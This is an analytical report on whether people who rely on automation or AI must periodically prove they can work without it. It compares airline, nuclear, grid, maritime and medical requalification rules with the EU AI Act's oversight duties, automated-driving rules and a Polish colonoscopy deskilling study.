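Eight recoveries in a row are too few to show that pilots rarely fail to recover from a stall. Even pilots who failed a quarter of the time would recover from eight in a row about one time in ten, since 0.75^8 is about 0.10. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 100, a regulator would need to see 299 recoveries without a failure, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. At the recent rate, American airlines would take centuries to have that many real stalls, but examiners could collect the results from simulators within a year or two. The simulated stalls would have to be unexpected, or the results would be weak evidence of how pilots handle real ones.

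### Other explanations for the trend

The rule's timing makes it especially hard to compare the years before and after 2019. About a year after the deadline, the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Airlines flew an average of 34.5 million flights a year from 2021 to 2025, compared with 38.7 million in 2025, so there were fewer chances for rare accidents. Many pilots also went months without flying, which could have hidden some of the benefit of better training.

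Meanwhile, airlines have replaced older aircraft with newer ones, many of which have computers that normally stop pilots from exceeding safe limits. Besides the training rule, the FAA published advice on stall training in 2012 and raised the required qualifications for first officers in 2013. It also encouraged airlines to begin the new exercises before the deadline, so some pilots had probably done them well before 2019.

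Accidents had been declining for decades in any case. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, a 2025 paper on trainee pilots, reports a fall from 40 fatal accidents per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in a recent five-year period. The paper credits training, but engines, navigation and weather forecasting also improved greatly over those decades.

Stall warnings would give researchers much more data than crashes. They are about 100 times as common as full stalls, so the seven years with eight known stalls should have produced around 800 warnings. Researchers could use recorded flight data to see how quickly pilots lowered the nose after each warning, and compare pilots who had done the new training with those who hadn't. Airlines that started the training early would be particularly useful, because their pilots flew in the same years and general conditions as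 pilots who were still waiting for it.

### Leonidov's count of 73 events

Leonidov tried to estimate how often weak flying skills contribute to loss of control. He identified 73 accidents and incidents from 2010 to 2024 in reports by IATA, ICAO, Airbus and Boeing. In 41 of them, or 56 percent, the reports cited poor manual flying, slow recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs.

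| Phase of flight | Loss-of-control events | Events citing one of these factors |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise or high altitude | 18 | 12 (67%) |
| Approach | 31 | 19 (61%) |
| Go-around | 14 | 7 (50%) |
| Other | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| Total | 73 | 41 (56%) |

Leonidov concludes that manual flying deficiencies contribute to more than half of these events, but his count doesn't support a claim that strong. A crew that reacts too late may fly well once it understands the problem, and a confused pilot with excellent hand control can still make the wrong input. Leonidov doesn't report how many of the 41 events fall under each factor, so the share that involved poor handling could be much smaller. The differences between phases of flight are also based on small numbers.

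His sources are mostly annual summaries rather than full investigations, and he doesn't list the 73 events, so nobody can check how he classified them. He names no report later than a 2023 edition, so it is unclear how he covered 2024. He acknowledges that the effect of fading skill is difficult to isolate.

The count also leaves out crews who had similar trouble and recovered. If pilots with little manual practice recovered as often as pilots with plenty, more practice might not prevent many accidents, even if investigators mentioned poor flying in every crash report. Leonidov's figures are a reason to train pilots in recognition as well as handling, but they can't show how many accidents that training would prevent.

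## Other occupations that must practise or prove rarely used skills

Regulators also require nuclear reactor operators, electricity grid operators, ships' officers and doctors who read mammograms to keep up certain skills. Some of these skills let people do their normal job without automation, as when a navigator finds a ship's position without GPS. Others are for rare emergencies that may not involve an automation failure, as when operators restart a grid after a total blackout. The fallback skills needed for AI-assisted work are mostly of the first kind, which these four occupations have much less experience of testing than the second.

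### Nuclear control room operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who work a reactor's controls and the senior operators who direct them. Each licence covers one plant and lasts six years. To keep it, operators must complete consecutive requalification programmes of no more than 24 months each, according to the eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*. They must also pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. This is stricter than the airline rule, which may let a first officer substitute simulator courses for a proficiency check.

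In the operating test, examiners walk operators through the plant and then watch them work, usually in a simulator. The eCFR also includes teamwork in the control room among the abilities to test.

The requalification rule also lists 27 tasks for operators to practise, 12 of them every year and 15 every two years. A few involve working without automation, such as controlling the water supply to the steam generators by hand during startup and shutdown, and changing the reactor's power by at least 10 percent using manual controls. Most of the others are emergencies or faults, such as a loss of coolant or control rods that won't move. In one task, practised every two years, operators must deal with a malfunction in an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. This is probably the nearest equivalent to an autopilot disconnecting.

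Listing manual control separately from emergencies is a good idea, because practice at one doesn't guarantee skill at the other. But the list is weakened by giving senior operators credit for directing a task while somebody else performs it. The NRC may also approve replacing the list with a programme based on the plant owner's own analysis of the job. American airlines with a similar freedom mostly left full stalls and upsets out of their training until the FAA made them compulsory.

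The owner usually gives the tests too, and the NRC can accept its statement that an operator passed. The NRC can also ask for copies of the tests or give its own. If an operator fails, the NRC may require more training, and proof of its completion, before the operator returns to duty. Owners must keep each operator's examination answers, test results and remedial training records until the licence is renewed. A record-keeping rule like this would have helped at Colgan Air, whose electronic records lacked the detail to reveal its captain's pattern of failures.

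Operators must also work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before they can work alone again. The requirement keeps them familiar with the plant, but an operator could meet it by watching automatic systems work normally for 56 hours.

### A simulator that copies the plant

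The NRC made a simulator part of every operating test only in 1987. Before then, the industry and the public had pointed to problems with the technology, and few simulators copied a specific plant, according to the Federal Register (2001). In 1987 the NRC also required licence applicants to make five significant changes to the reactor's power or nuclear reaction on the real plant.

Applicants can now make those changes in a simulator that copies their plant, provided that it models the latest load of fuel. The eCFR's *§ 55.46 Simulation facilities* requires owners to test the simulator throughout its life and correct any differences they find. Before the NRC examines anyone, owners must let it see the result of any performance test the simulator has failed if they haven't yet fixed the fault. Airline examiners must know their simulators' limits too, but a reactor operator has the advantage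 of practising on a copy of the one plant the licence covers.

A simulator that accurately reproduces a nuclear plant's normal operation can still be wrong about an accident. A plant's owner cannot cause a serious loss of coolant to check the model, just as no airline would repeatedly stall an airliner to collect data. The NRC requires the simulator to respond correctly only in the conditions "to which the simulator has been designed to respond", so examiners depend on its designers to have anticipated the right accidents.

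The NRC estimates that the paperwork for licensing and requalifying operators takes 171,299 hours a year, roughly the working time of 82 full-time employees. This does not include the cost of instructors or simulators.

It is hard to say how much this testing improves safety. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. No American power reactor has had a comparable accident since. But the industry changed its equipment, procedures and training afterwards, so the record can't show how much the yearly test contributed, or whether a test every two years would do as well.

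### New reactors and longer intervals

The NRC no longer sets the retesting interval for operators at some future plants. In March 2026 it published Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors. One section, the eCFR's *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, covers "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, which are meant to control accidents without depending on their operators. The plant's owner proposes how often to retest operators, and the NRC must approve the programme before the owner uses it.

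The new rule is firmer than the old one about failure, requiring owners to take operators who fail off duty until they have retrained and passed another examination. Like the rules for existing plants, it forbids anything that could make a test inconsistent from one person to the next, even if nobody meant to cheat. Warning a colleague about the next day's scenario would clearly break that ban.

Letting the owner propose an interval makes sense if the plant relies less on its operators, but it also gives the owner a reason to ask for a long interval. Because researchers know little about how quickly these skills fade, the NRC may struggle to prove that a proposed interval is too long.

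Existing plants may get more freedom as well. The NRC is revising its main rules on operators' licences (NRC, *The Future of Operator Licensing*, 2026). Its September proposal would make the licensing of control room staff more flexible (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date for the final rule. The yearly test remains a legal requirement until then.

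### Electricity grid operators

Grid operators prepare to restart the grid after a total blackout, which most of them will never have to do. Most power stations can't restart without outside electricity to run their pumps and controls, so operators first have to start a generator that doesn't need it, called a blackstart resource. They use it to energise a line to the next power station, then build up separate sections of the grid and join them together. If they connect too many customers too early, the frequency can drop and the section can collapse again.

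The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards for grid restoration, and federal regulators make them binding in the United States. NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3* requires companies that run transmission grids to train their control room operators in restoration every year. The training must cover the company's restoration plan, the order of restoration, and how to reconnect sections safely. *Reliability Standard EOP-006-3* requires yearly training for the operators who coordinate restoration across several companies.

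Other workers get less training. Field staff who have unusual switching jobs in the restoration plan and staff who start blackstart generators must have at least two hours every two calendar years, even though they may never have done these jobs for real.

None of these requirements includes a test that an individual operator can fail. A company must show a copy of the training material to prove that it has given the yearly training. *PER-005-2 — Operations Personnel Training*, a broader NERC standard, requires the names of the people trained, the title of the course and the dates. An inspector could tell from these records that an operator attended, but not how well the operator could rebuild a grid.

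NERC requires companies to prove that their blackstart generators can start, but oddly requires only attendance records for the people who must decide what to connect to them. Companies must test each generator at least once every three calendar years, record how long it takes to start, and check that it can start without help from the grid. They must also verify every five years, by simulation, testing or analysis of real events, that the restoration plan would work.

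Grid operators do face some individual assessment elsewhere. They must pass an examination to get the NERC certificate they need. In 2010 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved a standard that required employers to verify that each operator could perform the assigned tasks. Some operators must also have emergency training on a simulator or similar technology, according to Bose, Podmore and Spanel. The restoration standard adds drills when the regional coordinator asks for them, but these test whole organisations more than individuals.

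NERC's regional bodies enforce the standards against companies, so they would penalize the employer. Widespread blackouts are so rare that there is little evidence that the training works. A faster recovery after one could also be due to better equipment, a smaller area to restore or good weather. Companies could learn more by timing operators in simulated restorations and recording how often their rebuilt grids collapse.

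### Ships' officers

Navigation at sea is a clearer example of working without automation. The international STCW convention sets minimum standards for training and certifying seafarers. To qualify, deck officers on larger seagoing ships must be able to find their position from the sun and stars, from landmarks, and by dead reckoning (calculating it from speed, heading and time). More senior officers must also know how electronic navigation aids can mislead them and how to tell when this is happening. The 747 pilots needed a similar skill when their instruments were wrong.

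National maritime authorities examine officers on these skills before certifying them, but don't have to examine them again. Officers must show continued competence at least every five years, which they can do by serving 12 months at sea during that time, passing a test or completing an approved course. An officer could renew a certificate for decades without using a sextant, because service at sea counts even if the officer navigates only by GPS. Officers who can't meet any of the conditions lose the right to serve until they do.

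The 1995 grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* shows why this matters. Its GPS antenna cable came loose soon after it left Bermuda for Boston. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which did not account for wind or current, and the autopilot followed it for about 34 hours. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the more than 1,500 people on board died.

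The officers were qualified and had a second radio navigation system they could have used to check the GPS. The NTSB blamed their overreliance on the automation, among other causes. Skill with a sextant would not have helped unless they had thought to check the GPS position against another. A useful recurring test would be to give an officer a GPS position that drifts slowly and measure how far the ship strays before the officer notices.

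The US Naval Academy dropped its requirement to learn celestial navigation in the late 1990s, then brought the subject back in 2015 because officers needed a backup to GPS if an enemy attacked the satellites or the ship's computers. The STCW convention doesn't cover warships, so this was the Navy's own choice.

People may soon lose a skill they were taught only once, as the 747 pilots' trouble with radio beacons suggests. Midshipmen will probably also forget much of the basic celestial navigation they learn, unless they take sights at sea. The Academy has at least made relearning easier, since officers can recover a half-remembered method faster than they can learn a new one.

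### Doctors who read mammograms

Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration requires doctors who interpret mammograms to read at least 960 examinations every 24 months, or about 40 a month. The FAA advises airlines against setting such quotas for manual flying unless validated evidence supports them, partly, it seems, because pilots might practise at bad moments. Doctors don't have that problem, since reading another mammogram puts no one at extra risk.

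Clinics keep the records, and government inspectors check them every year. Doctors who read too few mammograms can't read them independently again until they have read 240 under supervision, or enough to bring their two-year total up to 960 if that is fewer. Clinics must also follow up positive mammograms to find out which patients had cancer, but doctors don't have to reach any particular score.

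There is some evidence that radiologists who read more mammograms perform better. Buist, Anderson and colleagues (2011), in *Influence of Annual Interpretive Volume on Screening Mammography Performance in the United States*, compared 120 radiologists and found that those who read more mammograms raised fewer false alarms while detecting a similar share of cancers. But good radiologists may attract more work, much as good pilots may choose to fly by hand more often. The result also doesn't show that 960 is the right minimum.

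The quota gives doctors little practice with cancers. American screening finds about five cancers in every thousand examinations, so a doctor at the minimum would see roughly five in two years, too few to judge the doctor's ability. A doctor who catches 90 percent of cancers has a 59 percent chance of catching all five (0.9^5), while one who catches 70 percent has a 17 percent chance (0.7^5). Britain's screening programme expects its readers to interpret 5,000 examinations a year and also gives them sets of difficult test cases through a scheme called PERFORMS. These sets can contain far more cancers than a normal week's work, and the organisers know which cases show cancer.

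The American regulation counts the examinations a doctor interprets, and it doesn't mention AI. A reading made with AI presumably counts, because the doctor still interprets the images and signs the report. If so, a doctor could meet the quota while using AI on every mammogram, like a pilot who flies by hand every week but always follows the flight director.

Doctors get much more unaided practice if they read the images before seeing the AI's marks. They were supposed to use early computer-aided detection software this way, as a second look. The regulator could keep its quota and require doctors to read some of the 960 unaided first, which would take a little extra time. The software could record the doctor's first opinion, which would also help to show whether unaided skill was fading.

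### What the four occupations have in common

| Who | What the rule requires | How often | Who checks | If the person falls short | Does it test work without automation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | Operating test | Yearly | Plant owner, overseen by the NRC | More training before returning to duty | Partly |
| Grid operators | Restoration training | Yearly | Employer, audited by NERC's regional bodies | No pass mark for individuals | No, it prepares them for an emergency |
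| Ships' officers | Sea service, a test or a course | Every 5 years | National maritime authority | No valid certificate | At entry, but not necessarily afterwards |
| Mammogram readers | 960 readings | Every 24 months | Clinic and government inspectors | Supervised reading | No, and AI readings probably count |

Only the nuclear rule clearly requires a repeated test, and even that test mixes manual control with emergencies. The other three rules mostly count attendance, service or volume, which are easy to check. These counts are reasonable evidence of skill when people do the work themselves, but much weaker evidence once automation does part of it. The mammography quota, for example, could stay the same while guaranteeing less and less practice.

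People in all four occupations need a licence, a certificate or specific qualifications to do the work, so the regulator can identify who is responsible. Because it already controls entry, it can also set conditions for staying in the occupation. The tasks are also narrow enough to describe. An examiner can ask someone to find a ship's position or respond to a loss of coolant, but would find it harder to test whether a manager can still "think without AI".

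These rules guard against serious mistakes, most of which are rare. People therefore can't rely on everyday experience to keep the skill, and employers may not notice a decline until something goes badly wrong. Missed cancers are more common than reactor accidents, but a doctor may not learn about one for a year or more, if at all.

These features make a requirement practical, but they don't guarantee one. American doctors who read chest X-rays are also licensed, do a well-defined task and can make fatal mistakes, yet no federal rule sets a similar quota for them. Mammography has a quota because Congress singled it out after concern about poor-quality screening, much as Congress ordered stall training after the Colgan crash.

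## What AI rules now ask of the people meant to take over

Laws written for AI mostly regulate the companies that develop or use it. The most detailed one, the European Union's AI Act, will require some of those companies to put competent people in charge of an AI system and give them a way to stop it, but it doesn't require those people to show that they can do the work without the AI. Some rules that weren't written with AI in mind come closer, including exams for doctors and road tests for elderly drivers.

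### Oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use one at work. A hospital that buys scan-reading software is a deployer. The strictest duties cover only "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain products or for listed purposes such as sorting emergency calls, screening job applicants and running the electricity supply. A programmer's coding assistant would normally not be high-risk.

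Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, the design must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency called automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
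- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Watching for faults belongs on the list, since the Asiana crew failed at it. But the duty is to build a suitable product, which a provider can do with clear displays and good instructions, even if the people who later use the system are poor at monitoring it.

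The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. An employer therefore has to choose particular people, but the article doesn't define the necessary competence, require a test of it or set an interval for rechecking it.

"Necessary competence" may already include some fallback competence, because only someone who can do the work can reliably catch some of its errors. A manager who doesn't speak Polish can see that a Polish translation is missing two pages, but not that it reverses the meaning of a clause. For some systems, a regulator might decide that overseers need the full skill. Even then, the employer could rely on a diploma from twenty years ago to show that they have it.

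Providers could also require practice in their instructions for use. Article 14 allows them to leave some oversight measures to the deployer, and Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the instructions. If a provider wrote that radiologists must read fifty scans a month unaided, a hospital would presumably have to comply. But few providers are likely to write such a requirement, because it would mean telling customers to use their product less.

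The Act comes closest to requiring people to do the work themselves in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. These people compare faces in every case, so they get regular practice. However, they already know the AI's answer, and nobody tests how well they do. EU or national law can also waive the double check in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which probably include many of the most important uses.

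The duty on automation bias is weaker still. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 paper on its legal implications, argues that the duty is hard to enforce and that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. An inspector can check that a training course mentions automation bias much more easily than they can check whether a tired employee with forty cases left still looks at each one properly.

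### Stopping a system and doing its work

Airliners have had a version of Article 14's stop button for decades. The Asiana pilot switched off his autopilot without difficulty, but then didn't control the speed himself. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected by itself, so the pilots didn't need a way to stop it.

How much fallback skill matters in other work depends on how soon people must take over after the system stops. If a bank switches off the AI that scores loan applications, customers wait a few days, but an emergency service that switches off the AI that ranks its calls needs staff who can rank them within minutes, however good the system's stop button is.

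Fallback skill is essential when the work can't wait for people to repair the AI, replace it or relearn the task. A loan officer could take a week to get back into practice without much harm, but an airline pilot may have less than a minute to take over.

Overriding a system usually takes more skill than stopping it, because the overseer has to decide that a particular output is wrong. But overriding an output is not always the same as doing the work. If an AI can only answer "approve" or "refuse", an overseer can reverse it by choosing the other answer, but a doctor who rejects an AI's draft treatment plan is left without a plan.

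### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It weakened one of these duties and postponed the others.

| Duty | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | Already in force, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Oversight (Articles 14 and 26) for listed uses, such as emergency calls | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
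| Oversight (Articles 14 and 26) for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 4 covers all AI systems, including ordinary chatbots used at work. It originally required companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and the European Commission left enforcement to national authorities. Companies now only have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and don't have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The lawmakers said the old duty didn't suit every company and burdened small ones in particular.

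If no level is required, a test has nothing to enforce. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, says in its guidance *AI literacy* that companies don't need standardised training or outside certificates, and that the authorities don't have to check their measures regularly in advance. It does recommend keeping records and offering refresher training. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm, so a company might have to answer for poor training after an accident.

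The old version would not have protected fallback skill either, because AI literacy means understanding AI. A nurse could take an excellent course on chatbot errors and still forget how to calculate a dose by hand.

Because Articles 14 and 26 have been delayed, neither oversight duty applies as of December 2026. Many systems will also be exempt later. If a provider first sells a high-risk model before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A private clinic could buy an old design in 2029 and apparently have no duty under Article 26 to assign a competent overseer. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Providers update AI software often, which may bring many systems under the rules sooner, but the exemption also gives some providers a reason to avoid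 a major redesign.

### Machinery

Under the amendments, Article 14 will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the EU's machinery law that reflect Article 14 and several other parts of the AI Act, including those on quality management, record-keeping and serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission doesn't have to carry over Article 26, so a factory could receive a machine that workers are able to stop but have no duty under AI law to put a competent person in charge of it. General EU safety law already requires employers to train workers for their jobs, which partly makes up for this omission, and Article 26 would not have required a test anyway.

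Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the change leaves workers' safeguards unsettled for two years. This overstates the immediate loss, because the AI Act's product rules had not started to apply and lawmakers have now postponed them to August 2028 for other products too. Workers will be worse off if the Commission finishes late or writes weaker requirements, and Ståhl and Romani have good reason to worry about both.

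They give the example of a forklift driver whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes by hand just in time. The driver's fallback competence prevents an accident, but they conclude that companies must test the system properly and make its failures traceable. They want those who design, make and deploy the technology to be held accountable, not workers.

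A serious objection to testing individuals is that, after an accident, a company could point to a driver's poor score instead of its own faulty brakes. Aviation deals with this partly by requiring airlines to train pilots before testing them, and by having investigators examine the aircraft and the airline as well as the crew. An AI skills test without similar protections could easily become a way to shift blame onto workers.

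The AI Act lets EU countries adopt laws more favourable to workers where employers use AI, according to a clause in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. Paid time for unaided practice would easily fit that clause, but a compulsory test that workers could lose their jobs for failing would be harder to describe as favourable to them.

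### Automated cars

Car drivers are the largest group of people who may have to take over from automation at short notice. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on motorway-type roads and are "in primary control of the vehicle", according to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. The first version of the regulation allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h in a single lane, so the systems were useful mainly in traffic jams. A later version allows lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h, according to *ALKS*, by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW.

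When the driver has to take over again, the system issues a transition demand. It must also switch off any film or game on the car's built-in displays, according to a copy of the regulation published by MarkLines, an automotive information service. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must be able to stop by itself. In most cases it must give the driver at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. The car must also monitor whether the driver is available, using signs such as eye and head movements.

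All of this shows that the driver is awake and in the seat, but not that he or she can still drive well. The regulation covers the car and leaves drivers' behaviour to national rules. Germany, for example, lets drivers turn their attention away while the system is driving, provided they stay ready to take over when it signals them to. Owning such a car doesn't mean they have to take another driving test.

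Cars that can stop automatically have an advantage over airliners, which can't pull over. This reduces the need for fallback skill but doesn't remove it. Stopping in lane is fairly safe in a traffic jam but much less safe on a fast motorway. And if the driver takes over when asked, the car won't make its emergency stop, and the driver may then handle a wet bend badly after months of letting the car steer.

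Most countries test drivers once, before they get a licence, but a few places test some drivers again. Illinois requires drivers aged 87 and over to pass a road test every year to renew their licences; until July 2026 the tests began at 79. In Japan, drivers aged 75 and over who have committed certain traffic offences must pass a practical test at renewal. These tests are compulsory, repeated and individual, and people who fail can lose the right to drive. But they deal with ageing and bad driving, so a 40-year-old whose car has done the motorway driving for ten years doesn't have to take one.

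Newer rules don't change this. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They set common safety requirements and a shared method of validating vehicles, and they require clear guidance for users. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the regulations in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but pointed out that a vehicle's technical ability to drive doesn't ensure that an everyday driver will know how to use it safely. Its clubs plan to educate drivers themselves, which is useful but voluntary.

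### Medical devices and doctors' exams

The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. It reviews whether a device is safe and effective, but American law keeps it from interfering with how doctors use approved devices on their patients. It can restrict a device to people with particular training or experience if they need that background to use it safely. Because that power concerns skill in using the device, it would be an awkward basis for testing whether a doctor can manage without it.

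In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that doctors must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Doctors need skill and time to do this, but the exemption doesn't require anyone to check that they have either.

Medical organisations have recognised the danger more directly than most lawmakers. In guidance on large AI models first issued in January 2024, the World Health Organization warned that doctors who hand routine work to computers could lose skills, and might then be unable to challenge an algorithm or complete some tasks during a network failure. The American College of Physicians said that year that doctors must remain able to make clinical decisions independently when AI support is unavailable. This is almost a standard for fallback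 competence, but it is only a recommendation and doesn't specify a test or how often to repeat it.

Doctors do face repeated tests for other reasons. To keep their certificates, most doctors certified by the American Board of Internal Medicine must either take an exam every ten years or answer timed questions at home over a five-year cycle. A doctor who fails can eventually lose the certificate, which many hospitals and insurers expect even though it isn't a legal licence.

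This is probably the best counterexample to the idea that people in AI-dependent work never have to prove their competence again. But the exams mainly measure knowledge, so a doctor could pass without examining a patient or carrying out a procedure. Doctors who answer the questions at home may also look things up, so their scores are poor evidence of what they could do with the computers down. A supervised exam is better evidence, but ten years is a long interval given how much skill people can lose in a few months.

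### Lawyers and auditors

The American Bar Association's main guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duty of competence to these tools. Lawyers must reasonably understand what a tool can and can't do, and must check its output as closely as the tool and the task require. Careful checking would keep some skills in use, because a lawyer who reads every case an AI cites is still practising legal research. But the opinion doesn't require lawyers to show that they could have found those cases themselves. Most American states require lawyers to complete a set number of hours of continuing education, but like the grid operators' yearly training, this mainly shows that they attended.

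In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. Sanctions like this give lawyers a strong reason to check citations. They do less to prevent skill decay, because judges and opponents notice invented cases far more easily than a good argument that a lawyer failed to think of.

In June 2025, Britain's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits that concentrates on how firms use and document the tools. In a review published alongside it, the regulator found that the six largest firms weren't formally measuring how automated tools affected audit quality. They probably know little, then, about how the tools affect their auditors' unaided skill.

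### The White House Accord

The most prominent recent American agreement on AI doesn't deal with users' skills. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here means AI in general.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their most advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. All four layers apply to companies that train and deploy the models, not to a hospital or law firm that subscribes to one.

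The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The Accord could still reduce the need for fallback skill if it made AI systems fail less often. But more reliable automation also gives people fewer chances to practise, as airline pilots have found.

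### Scoring the rules on four points

A rule equivalent to the airline pilot's check would apply to an identifiable person, require that person to perform without the AI, repeat the test at fixed intervals and impose a consequence for failing. The table gives each rule one point for each of these four features, or half a point if the rule has the feature only in part.

| Rule or guidance | Identifiable person | Performance without the AI or automation | Periodic test | Consequence for failing | Score |
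|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airline proficiency check | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | 3.5 |
| AI Act, Article 4 (literacy) | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (design) | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| AI Act, Article 26 (overseers) | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes | Partly, if the driver responds | No | No | 1.5 |
| Illinois road test from age 87 | Yes | Yes, presumably | Yes | Yes | 4 |
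| US medical device rules | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Internal medicine certification | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | 3.5 |
| American Bar Association opinion | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| British audit guidance | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| White House Accord | No | No | No | No | 0 |

Several of these rules carry penalties for something other than a failed test, so those penalties don't count here. A company that breaches Article 26, for example, could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for smaller firms. But it wouldn't breach the article just because an overseer couldn't do the work alone, unless a regulator read "necessary competence" to include that ability.

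Individual scores shouldn't carry much weight. The Illinois road test scores higher than the airline check, partly because pilots may use the autopilot for part of the check, even though a short drive in ordinary traffic is far easier than handling an engine failure in a simulator. The overall pattern is more informative. The rules with high scores predate current AI tools and exist for other reasons, while those written for AI or automated driving score no more than 1.5.

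Doctors take repeated exams, nuclear operators take a yearly operating test, and some elderly drivers have to prove their skill every year, so it is too broad to say that AI-dependent work has no equivalent of the pilot's check. But none of the AI laws and guidance in the table requires a particular person to pass a repeated test of doing the AI's share of the work without it. Some employers may run such tests voluntarily, and national rules for a particular job may require one.

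From December 2027, the AI Act will require emergency services in the EU to choose competent people to oversee any new AI system they introduce to rank calls. A regulator that wanted to test fallback competence would then know whom to test, but would still have to decide what those people should do when the AI is off and how well.

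## Designing a fallback test for AI-assisted work: the example of colonoscopy

A test of fallback competence is easiest to design where employers already measure how well people do the work, as hospitals do for colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a flexible camera through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while looking for growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so doctors remove them. A common measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Many endoscopists now use AI software that scans the live picture and marks possible polyps.

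### Detection rates in four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced this software at the end of 2021. The clinics were in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the doctors kept doing many procedures without it. The researchers compared these unaided procedures with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. They left out each clinic's first 100 procedures after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the software.

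The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 procedures done without AI, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could be small or large. The fall remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

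The doctors apparently missed mainly the less dangerous growths. The number of advanced adenomas they found per procedure hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and they found six cancers before and eight after. The cancer counts are too small to rule out a change in cancer detection.

Critics offered other explanations for the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

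Budzyń and colleagues counted only diagnostic procedures, which increased mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and this let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic procedures, which weakens the workload argument. But the patients may also have changed in ways the researchers didn't measure. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, so they couldn't check whether the doctors were hurrying.

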